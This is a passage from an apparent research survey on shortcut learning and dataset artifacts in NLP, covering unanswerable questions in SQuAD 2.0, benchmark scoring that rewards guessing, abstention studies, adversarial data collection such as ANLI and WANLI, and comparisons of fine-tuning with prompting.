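Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Paid workers wrote up to five for each paragraph. Each question had to mention things from the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer, so that a model couldn't spot the unanswerable questions by their lack of overlap with the text. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, with the Act as the plausible wrong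 answer.

The best of three models scored 66.3 F1, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for always abstaining. About half of the models' wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the plausible answers that the workers had provided. Within two years, models had passed the human score.

But the workers had left artifacts of their own. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. They then added a negation to every test question. BERT models trained on four other datasets often gave the same answer as before, but the one trained on SQuAD 2.0 kept its answer less than 3% of the time. This model may have understood negation, or it may have learned that "n't" means "unanswerable".

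The option to abstain makes partial-input scores harder to interpret. Sen and Saffari also removed the questions, and the SQuAD 2.0 model still scored 49.5. Half of these test questions are unanswerable, so always abstaining would score about the same, and the result is not clear evidence of artifacts.

Models can learn shortcuts to the label "unanswerable", just as they can to "contradiction". *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports evidence that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and judge answerability mainly from that sentence. An attack using negation could make them call answerable questions unanswerable. Collecting questions from people who want the answer doesn't fully solve the problem. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) found that, in two datasets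 built that way, models could easily predict from the question alone whether the document would answer it.

### Why tests reward guessing

Benchmarks often give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, abstaining is then penalized as much as an error, so $c = 1$ and the threshold $1-c$ is zero. A model therefore scores highest by always guessing.

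Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep making up answers because benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. If two models know the same facts and only one guesses when unsure, that one will rank higher. Developers who optimise for such rankings therefore favour guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

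OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and $c = 0.2$ for an abstention, its average penalty is about 0.75, compared with 0.36 for the newer one. Still, more than half of the answers the newer model gave were wrong.

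Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a few extra tests for made-up answers won't outweigh all the others. For instance, a benchmark could give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −4 for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of $p - 4(1-p)$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. Like Chow's rule with $c = 0.2$, which has the same threshold, this scoring discourages guesses that the model gives a low probability, but not confident answers that come from a shortcut.

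### Reasoning models that answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have a false premise or no known answer, and others omit a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. The paper measures the recall of 20 models, which is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

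Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters barely changed its average recall. Training models to reason step by step lowered recall by an average of 24% in two comparisons between a reasoning model and the model it was built from. Recall fell even on maths and science questions, where the same training improved accuracy. The reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

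These were models from 2025 or earlier, and later work suggests that much of the problem is that models fail to act on their doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on maths problems with flaws such as an undefined operation. By the end of the reasoning, probes of a model's activations could tell whether the problem was answerable with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers monitored the activations and intervened to encourage abstention, recall rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for the strongest, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1 to 1.5 points. Probes worked well here but failed in Wang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because a missing number doesn't strongly suggest a particular answer.

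Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, changed the training instead. They found that models typically notice missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on. Their reward for a response is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the first sentence that notes the missing information. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10, reasons for 40 sentences and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns 0.917.

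The researchers fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Recall rose by 15 to 18 points on average (the paper gives both 14.7% and 0.175), accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler reward, given only for correct answers and abstentions, also improved recall but lowered accuracy by 2 points. However, the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks. AbstentionBench made some of its maths questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, so a model could learn to abstain on short questions.

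### Asking instead of abstaining

A model can ask the user for missing context when it needs it, whereas richer training data has to include that context in advance. For the film review, the model would only need to ask whether the film was better or worse than expected. If asking carries a penalty of $q$ and the reply determines the answer, asking is better than answering when $q < 1-p$, and better than abstaining when $q < c$. A model that is 99.99% confident still won't ask, because it estimates $1-p$ to be only 0.0001.

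A model also shouldn't ask when a default answer will do, as with the question about who is president. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe how to tell when a guess is reasonable as an open research question.

In its published guidelines for its models, OpenAI prefers a clarifying question to a confident answer that may be wrong. The experiments on abstention reveal little about how well models ask such questions, because both AbstentionBench and Tsvilodub and colleagues count a clarifying question as a form of abstention and don't score whether it was the right one. QuestBench, one of the two benchmarks in the 2026 study, would suit a test of question quality because its makers removed a single variable from each school maths problem, but Tsvilodub and colleagues used it only to check whether models abstain. They leave better clarifying questions to future work.

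### Whether abstaining reduces shortcut use

These experiments show that training can make models abstain more often. Schwartz and Stanovsky hypothesised that such models would rely less on shortcuts when they do answer, but the experiments don't measure this, and nobody appears to have tested it directly.

The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. NLI's "neutral" label is a kind of "can't tell" option, but models trained on SNLI and MNLI still learned shortcuts, including shortcuts to "neutral". Wang and colleagues trained their models to reply "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. As the link between surnames and attributes grew stronger, the models gave this reply less often and recalled fewer facts about familiar people. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

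*MaskTune* (2022) combines abstention with masking, which reduces a trained image classifier's reliance on the first cues it found. The method hides those cues and fine-tunes the classifier for one more pass, so that it has to find others. The aim is then to abstain when the cues disagree. If the training pictures all show cows on grass, for example, the classifier should answer only when both the cow and the grass are present.

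Researchers could test this directly by training two models on the same reviews, including many that contain "great" but whose sentiment is unclear. For one model, they would label the unclear reviews "can't tell". For the other, they would label them "positive" or "negative" at random. They would then test both models on clearly negative reviews that contain "great", perhaps written by people trying to fool a model. If the first model did better, the "can't tell" label itself would have helped, not just the extra reviews. The comparison would have to be at equal coverage, with both models answering the same share of the test reviews, because a model could also avoid mistakes by abstaining on every review that contains "great".

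## Collecting data interactively

In interactive collection, workers get feedback while they write, either from a model's predictions or from a researcher who reads their work. SNLI's workers never saw how a model classified their sentences, so nothing warned them when they fell into an easy habit. The best-known version of interactive collection pays workers to write examples that a model gets wrong. If the model relies on a shortcut, workers should soon find it and write the counterexamples that the dataset lacks.

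### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used this method to build a dataset known as ANLI. Each round has four steps:

1. A worker gets a short passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model classifies the hypothesis, and the worker sees the probability it gives to each label. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones.
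3. Two other workers check each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties.
4. The researchers train a new model on all the data so far, and the next round starts with that model.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

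The test sets contain only confirmed examples that fooled the model. The training sets also include hypotheses that the model got right, which nobody checked. The table gives the size of each round and the accuracy of three RoBERTa models. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33%. "All data" means SNLI, MNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
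|---|---|---|---|
| Model the workers tried to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Attempts that fooled it, after checking | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Accuracy, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Accuracy, trained on all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Accuracy, all data but hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

The models became harder to fool, with workers needing an average of 3.4 tries per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the second. The third round added passages from news, fiction and court transcripts, which explains the slight rise in the error rate that round. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell to 6.9%.

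The last row shows that the workers left new artifacts. A model trained only on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses scored 29–33% on ANLI's hypotheses, so the old cues no longer worked. After training on ANLI's hypotheses as well, it scored 43–50%. In rounds 2 and 3, the model that also read the passages scored less than 3 points higher. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the test sets, because a model trained on ANLI alone still got 86% right on MNLI.

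ANLI also did little about some older shortcuts. Adding it to RoBERTa's training data hardly changed accuracy on Naik and colleagues' stress tests for negation (62%) and word overlap (about 67%), though it raised accuracy on their numerical reasoning test from 62% to 81%. That gain fits what the workers wrote, since about a third of the examples in a sample from the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities.

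### Dynabench

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public website where visitors could try to fool a model at NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis or hate speech detection, and see which words had influenced its prediction. They hoped that a benchmark that grew with each round would not go out of date as SNLI had. They found early on, in the sentiment task, that people wrote more varied examples when they edited a sentence from a real review than when they started with an empty box.

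The platform later grew beyond data collection. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service that runs submitted models and measures their speed and memory use as well as their accuracy, and *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for creating new tasks. Facebook then passed the project to MLCommons, the organisation behind the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, and a notice in Facebook Research's *dynabench* repository sends contributors there. MLCommons set up a working group to develop Dynabench as a platform for benchmarking datasets and methods for working with data, as well as models.

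### A randomised comparison

ANLI had no control group of workers who wrote hypotheses for the same passages without a model. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled test of the method in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All the groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and got the same base pay, and workers earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model.

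The researchers then built three training sets of 11,300 questions each. The first had only questions that fooled BERT. The second had a random sample of the questions workers wrote while trying to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded. The third had ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The first column of results covers questions that other workers wrote to fool a RoBERTa model, and the remaining columns cover existing datasets.

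| Training questions | Written to fool RoBERTa | SQuAD | NewsQA | BioASQ | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 35.6 | 34.1 |
| Tried to fool BERT | 21.3 | 65.4 | 39.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary | 12.8 | 66.4 | 44.0 | 41.3 | 24.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, whose makers also required questions that fooled a model. It usually worsened results on other datasets. The losses were larger for BERT, which did significantly better on 9 of 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead, by more than 10 points on six of them.

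In the table, training on the random sample gave better results on all four existing datasets than training on the successful questions. Selecting only the successes therefore seems to do harm of its own. Training on the adversarial questions together with 23,100 existing ones reduced the disadvantage but did not remove it.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Kaushik and colleagues tested a single round of collection. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested many more. To make this affordable, they used only ten paragraphs as premises and collected 550 hypotheses in each of 20 rounds. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. There were only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed".

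NLI researchers wrote about 1,000 test hypotheses for the same paragraphs without using a model. The ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the data collected against the retrained model gave the best results, with 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, still below the 93.2% that people scored.

The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and they had fewer artifacts. A model that saw only the hypotheses got 69.7% right on the data collected against the retrained model and 75.4% on the ordinary data. The adversarial hypotheses also took workers longer to write and check, and each cost about twice as much.

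This result is compatible with Kaushik and colleagues', although it looks like the opposite. Adversarial data was no better in the early rounds, which agrees with their finding. The tests also differed. Kaushik and colleagues tested their models on datasets from other sources, while Wallace and colleagues used new hypotheses about paragraphs that the model had trained on. When Wallace and colleagues tested on HANS and MNLI's mismatched set, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy, and none improved on the starting model.

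Many rounds of adversarial writing can therefore cover a small domain more thoroughly than ordinary writing does, but these results give no evidence that the model learned to rely less on word overlap in general. Wallace and colleagues hope that the same process would produce broader gains with more premises. That would be expensive, because they collected about 700 training examples for each premise, whereas MNLI has three.

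### The blind spots of the model in the loop

The main risk is that the model people are trying to fool shapes the data. In the earlier dataset of 1,000 examples, a model that follows the shortcut gets the 50 counterexamples wrong and the rest right. If a builder kept only the examples that fooled this model, the shortcut would point to the wrong label every time. With two labels, a new model could then label all of those examples correctly by reversing the shortcut. Retraining the model between rounds should help, because workers could fool the reversed model with ordinary examples, which would bring the cue back towards balance.

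The data also contains too few examples of what the model already did well. In Kaushik and colleagues' validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus asked about something else. A model trained on their questions is therefore trained on fewer questions about dates, although people still ask them.

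Collecting test sets interactively can make comparisons between models unfair. Before training on any second-round data, BERT scored 32.6% on ANLI's second round and RoBERTa scored 19.3%, even though RoBERTa is the better model on MNLI and had seen more training data. BERT's score was about what guessing would give, while RoBERTa's was lower because workers had chosen those examples for fooling RoBERTa. A low score on such a test therefore depends partly on whether workers were trying to fool that model or a similar one.

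Kiela and colleagues responded by using two models with different designs as the target in a fourth round of NLI collection on Dynabench. There is also some evidence that adversarial data helps models other than the one it was collected against. Wallace and colleagues collected theirs against RoBERTa, then used it to train ALBERT. ALBERT scored 85.8% with the adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data, a smaller gain than RoBERTa's.

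### Feedback from linguists and new instructions

Feedback can come from a person instead. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had three groups of workers write NLI hypotheses over five weekly rounds. One group followed MNLI's procedure. For the second group, linguists studied each round's data and changed the rules for the next round. The linguists banned the words most closely tied to each label and paid small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise. The third group had the same rules and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

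The linguists' rules reduced the problems they targeted. Labels were harder to predict from the hypothesis alone than in the first group's data, and the gap widened over the rounds. Accuracy on some of HANS's non-entailments rose after the linguists introduced challenges about word overlap, although the difference between groups was statistically significant only for models that had already trained on MNLI. On MNLI's mismatched set and on ANLI, models performed about equally well whichever group's data they had trained on. The chatroom had no measurable effect. At \$40 an hour for a linguist's time, each example cost 31% more with the linguists' rules and 59% more with both the rules and the chatroom.

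Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, changed the writing task. They collected 8,500 examples with MNLI's instructions and 8,500 with each of four alternatives. The table compares three of the alternatives with the original instructions. The first column is the accuracy of a model that saw only hypotheses, so a lower number means fewer artifacts. The second is performance on a set of expert-written NLI examples (a correlation, multiplied by 100). The third is RoBERTa's average score on SuperGLUE, a group of eight language tasks, when it was trained on the NLI data first.

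| What the workers did | Hypotheses only | Expert NLI examples | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote from scratch (MNLI's method) | 57.9 | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| Read a whole paragraph as the premise | 48.3 | 31.7 | 70.3 |
| Edited a copy of the premise | 40.4 | 35.5 | 69.6 |
| Edited a similar sentence | 45.1 | 33.9 | 70.3 |

In the fourth alternative, workers wrote sentences that were true of one premise but not of a similar one, or the reverse. Training on their data gave a SuperGLUE score of 69.2. All four alternatives reduced artifacts but produced worse training data, though they still beat no NLI training, which gave 67.3.

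Bowman and colleagues suspect that giving annotators an empty text box encourages creativity that is useful for training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. They also found that models trained on 8,500 examples from ANLI's combined training data, which includes SNLI and MNLI, scored lower on the expert-written examples than models trained on the same number from MNLI (39.8 against 44.6). Reducing artifacts is therefore not enough to make a dataset better for training, and a builder who measures only artifacts could make it worse without noticing.

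### A model that writes and people who check

In WANLI, a language model did the writing and people did the checking. Liu and colleagues built it in five steps:

1. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, picked out the quarter of MNLI's training pairs on which its predictions had wavered most during training.
2. For each of these, the researchers found four pairs with the same label that RoBERTa represented in a similar way. These often needed similar reasoning.
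3. GPT-3 saw the five pairs and wrote new ones like them.
4. The researchers kept the half of the new pairs on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most.
5. Two workers labelled each remaining pair, and could revise or reject it.

For example, in one MNLI pair, the premise is that a part has a 5% chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that it has a 95% chance of having a defect. GPT-3 followed the pattern by writing a premise in which 1% of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis in which 99% were occupied.

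The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, and workers revised only 3.5% of them. The low rate was deliberate, because workers in pilots who revised more freely often reintroduced the familiar artifacts. The workers' labels mattered more than their edits, because GPT-3 often missed the intended relation. The original pairs were balanced across the labels, but only 15% of the new ones were contradictions.

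The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-large after training on different data.

| Training data | Training pairs | HANS | NLI diagnostics | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 32.4 |
| MNLI and ANLI | 556,000 | 77.9 | 66.8 | 53.8 |
| MNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0 | 71.6 | 36.8 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 72.7 | 41.1 |

Training on WANLI instead of MNLI raised accuracy on HANS by 11 points with about a quarter as much data. A model that scores 89.3% must get at least 78% of the entailments right, so the gain can't come just from answering "not entailed" more often. Adding MNLI to WANLI made the results worse, perhaps because most MNLI examples are easy. Adding ANLI to MNLI did not improve accuracy on HANS, which fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that their adversarial data did not help on HANS.

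It isn't clear which step produced the gains, because testing each one separately would have required paying for several more datasets. WANLI also depends on particular models. It used RoBERTa to choose the original pairs and filter the new ones, and the results in the table are also for RoBERTa, so another model might gain less. GPT-3 introduced word cues of its own.

Newer language models can do the job of ANLI's workers. GPT-5.2 rewrote the easy examples in SEA-NLI, the 2026 test of cultural knowledge, with two classifiers as the adversary. This makes many rounds of rewriting inexpensive, but the examples are still selected against those two classifiers and may not be as hard for other models.

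## Does large-scale fine-tuning make shortcuts worse?

A large training set gives a model correlations to learn, however builders collect it. As their last alternative to balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest a rule of thumb that once the best models score close to people on a task, researchers should consider replacing large-scale fine-tuning with zero-shot or few-shot methods. A model that never trains on SNLI's hypotheses can't learn the correlations that workers left in them. By 2022, a large training set was no longer always necessary, since some few-shot methods matched people on certain tasks with a few dozen examples.

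They are cautious about which tasks this covers. They find it plausible that a model learns sentiment analysis or parsing just by learning to predict text, and equally plausible that it doesn't learn summarisation or dialogue that way. They still want people to build datasets, but mainly large test sets, which can detect smaller differences between models.

They also caution that a handful of examples can carry a correlation of their own, though they expect less trouble when the examples are in a prompt and the weights don't change. They add that a model can pick up correlations in pretraining, before anyone chooses between prompting and fine-tuning.

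Using few examples protects a model from weak correlations, such as the one left by the mildly biased annotator. But a small sample can also leave out the exceptions to a strong shortcut. In the earlier dataset, where the shortcut works on 950 of 1,000 examples, a random sample of 16 contains no counterexample 44% of the time ($0.95^{16}$). The shortcut and the intended rule then fit the sample equally well, and which one the model learns depends on which is easier to extract.

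### RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning

*Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence for the claim. They tested RoBERTa-large on the same tasks before and after fine-tuning. RoBERTa learns in pretraining to fill in missing words, so they got zero-shot answers by putting a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and comparing the probabilities of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". They then fine-tuned the model in the same format on 16 to 512 examples per label, using five random samples of each size.

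The table gives the median scores, with each ordinary test followed by a test of word overlap. The Scramble Test has pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the man and woman swapped. The Quora task is to recognise paraphrased questions. Scores for Quora and PAWS are F1, and the rest are accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test | Zero-shot | 512 per label | 512 per label, with penalty |
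|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| | HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| | Scramble Test | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |
| Quora questions | Quora questions | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| | PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the ordinary scores but lowered all three overlap scores. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, the fine-tuned model classified every entailment correctly but fewer than 10% of the non-entailments.

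A model trained on more examples also takes more training steps, so either could have caused the drop. To separate the two, Utama and colleagues trained a model on 32 examples per label for as many steps as one pass through 512 examples per label would take. It still did better on HANS than the model trained on more examples. When they trained for longer on the same examples, accuracy on the non-entailments dropped early and then stayed about level.

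They treated the loss as a kind of forgetting and added a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values:

$$L = \alpha L_{task} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{task}$ is the ordinary loss, $\theta_i$ is a weight and $\theta_i^*$ is its pretrained value. With $\lambda$ set to 5,000, moving a single weight by 0.01 adds $0.25(1-\alpha)$ to the loss. The share $\alpha$ grows during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. On the other two overlap tests, it recovered about a third of the lost points.

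The zero-shot model, though, got only 51.1% right on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, so it had little skill to lose in fine-tuning. Its 62.6% on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, suggests that it was somewhat sensitive to sentence structure and not strongly biased toward answering "entailment". The fine-tuned model is still the better choice for ordinary text.

These training sets are also small, since 512 examples for each of three labels is 1,536 pairs. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of MNLI, about 393,000 pairs, it scored 77.1% on HANS, well above the zero-shot score. They had counted 727 counterexamples to the overlap shortcut in MNLI, and at that rate a sample of 1,536 pairs would contain about three. So fine-tuning on a small set seems to give a lower HANS score than no fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on a very large set seems to give a higher score than either.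 The comparison is rough because the two studies used different input formats and lengths of training, but it is some evidence against the claim that large-scale fine-tuning in particular makes shortcuts worse.

### Losing what pretraining provided

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) offer one explanation for such losses in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Ordinary fine-tuning puts a new, randomly initialised output layer on top of a pretrained model and trains both together. While the output layer is still poor, the lower layers change to suit it. Their outputs change for inputs like the training data but much less for other inputs, so the same output layer no longer fits both.

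On ten image datasets, fine-tuning the whole model raised in-distribution accuracy by 2 points but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by 7 points, compared with training only the output layer. Training the output layer first and then the whole model gave the best accuracy on both, so part of the harm comes from how developers fine-tune.

This can't fully explain RoBERTa's losses, because Utama and colleagues' format reuses the pretrained output layer. When they added a new output layer instead, the HANS score was 52.6% rather than 54.8%, a small difference in the direction Kumar and colleagues' account predicts.

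Fine-tuning can do much more damage when nearly every training example contains an easy cue. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned two models with about a billion parameters each on SST-2, the set of film-review sentences. In a chosen share of the training data, Singh put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When that share rose from zero to 99%, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing, and Gemma 3 1B's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

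Most of the damage came when nearly all the training data had the cue. When 90% of it did, Llama was 14.4 points more accurate on test sentences with the cue than on those without it. The gap was 17.8 points at 95% and about 51 points at 99%. The kind of cue also mattered. When the sentences began with "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" instead, Gemma still scored 84.2% on ordinary sentences, even with the cue in 99% of the training data.

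More training data with the cue in the same share of sentences did not make shortcuts worse. The runs above seem to have used 2,000 training sentences, of which 20 lacked the cue. In a second experiment with 10,000 sentences, 99% of them with the cue, Llama scored 69.6% and Gemma 61.2%. Llama may have done better than in the earlier runs because it saw 100 sentences without the cue instead of 20.

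Singh also trained one linear classifier to read the sentiment from the model's internal representation and another to read the cue, then measured how closely the two classifiers' directions aligned. The directions aligned for capitals but hardly at all for the speaker labels, even though the classifiers could easily read both cues. Penalising this alignment during training raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points on both models, for capitals and for word overlap in MNLI. Four identical gains are unusual, so the result needs replication.

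These experiments show how badly fine-tuning can fail when the training data contains a planted cue. They don't compare fine-tuning with prompting, and real datasets seldom have a cue in 99% of their examples.

### Comparing models of the same size

Early comparisons tended to favour prompting over fine-tuning, but they often used models of very different sizes. One, for example, compared GPT-3 with RoBERTa-large, which has about 500 times fewer parameters. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same seven OPT models, which are language models from Meta with 125 million to 30 billion parameters.

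The researchers gave each model 16 examples from RTE or MNLI, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data, and repeated this with ten random samples. They left out MNLI's neutral pairs so that both tasks had two labels. They then tested the models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The table shows how many points higher average accuracy was with fine-tuning than with prompting.

| OPT parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
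|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Fine-tuning was clearly ahead of prompting at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. At 30 billion the two were about level, although the paper concludes that fine-tuning was better there too. With Pythia, another family of models, fine-tuning on RTE was level with prompting at one size and 2 to 8 points ahead at the others.

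Mosbach and colleagues also disagree with Utama and colleagues about the effect of more data. As they increased the fine-tuning set to 128 examples, their smallest models improved on the original task but still did poorly on HANS, much as RoBERTa had, while the larger models improved on both. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the disagreement to RoBERTa-large's small size, about 350 million parameters. This fits the evidence that better pretraining helps models learn from a few counterexamples.

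Prompting may have done worse than fine-tuning here because it hardly worked. Most of the prompted models scored close to 50% on HANS. With examples from MNLI, only the 30-billion-parameter model did well, and only in 4 of its 10 runs. A model scores 50% whether it guesses or always follows the overlap shortcut, so these results don't show that prompted models took the shortcut. Current models are much better at using prompts, so the comparison could come out differently for them. It also provides little evidence about large-scale fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned models were trained on only 128 examples.

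Results from both methods also varied a lot between random samples, and accuracy on HANS could change sharply during a single fine-tuning run. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 HANS examples were enough to identify the good stages of training. A developer with a few dozen out-of-distribution examples may therefore gain more from choosing when to stop training than from switching between prompting and fine-tuning.

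### Shortcuts in the prompt

A model can also learn a shortcut from its prompt, although Schwartz and Stanovsky expected fewer problems when the weights don't change. Tang, Kong and colleagues (*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, 2023) gave models four worked examples of a classification task and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to those with one label. They then added the same sentence to test inputs with a different label, so that a model following the cue would get them wrong.

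The table shows how many points of accuracy OPT models lost compared with ordinary prompts and test inputs. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and OLID contains offensive and inoffensive social media posts.

| OPT parameters | SST-2 | MR | CR | OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 21.8 | 17.5 | 49.8 | 29.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 27.4 | 17.4 | 58.6 | 20.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 20.1 | 49.2 | 25.1 |
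| 13 billion | 33.7 | 31.2 | 34.6 | 32.2 |

The largest model's accuracy on SST-2 dropped from 96.0% to 62.3%. When the extra sentence was in the worked examples but not in the test inputs, accuracy on the three review datasets changed by less than 5 points, so the sentence didn't simply confuse the models.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, but their results support this only in part. On the product reviews, the largest OPT model lost the least accuracy with the added sentence. It lost the most when the cue was a single word, dropping 24.4 points while the others dropped less than 8. The researchers also tested models on extracting a film's director or a flight's departure date from a sentence, with cues around the answer. They report the same trend there, but the 13-billion-parameter model lost less than the 1.3-billion one with every cue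 they tried. So the direction of the trend depends on the task and the cue, at least within this family of models.

Adding more worked examples reduced the loss in accuracy. A cue in one of eight examples did more harm than a cue in four of them, which the researchers found surprising and didn't explain. Choosing the examples that worked best on ordinary validation data didn't help. More natural cues, such as Shakespearean style, also lowered accuracy.

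Correct, natural-looking examples can also mislead a model, as in hindsight neglect, the task about bets in *Inverse Scaling*. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing \$50 and a 6% chance of winning \$5. He plays and wins \$5. The bet was a bad decision because its expected value is $0.06 \times 5 - 0.94 \times 50 = -46.7$ dollars. But in the worked examples only good bets pay off, so a model that follows this pattern will wrongly answer that the bet was a good decision.

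Many models began to do worse than chance beyond roughly $10^{22}$ training operations, but the trend then reversed for some. The accuracy of PaLM, a family of Google models, fell and then rose strongly as the models got larger, and GPT-4 did well. Anthropic's and DeepMind's models of the time did not recover.

The researchers suggest that a model may become capable of an easier task that resembles the real one before it becomes capable of the real one. The drop in performance from using a larger model can therefore be temporary. It isn't clear whether GPT-4 did well because of its size or its later training, since the researchers didn't know whether the version tested had also been fine-tuned on human feedback.

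### Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

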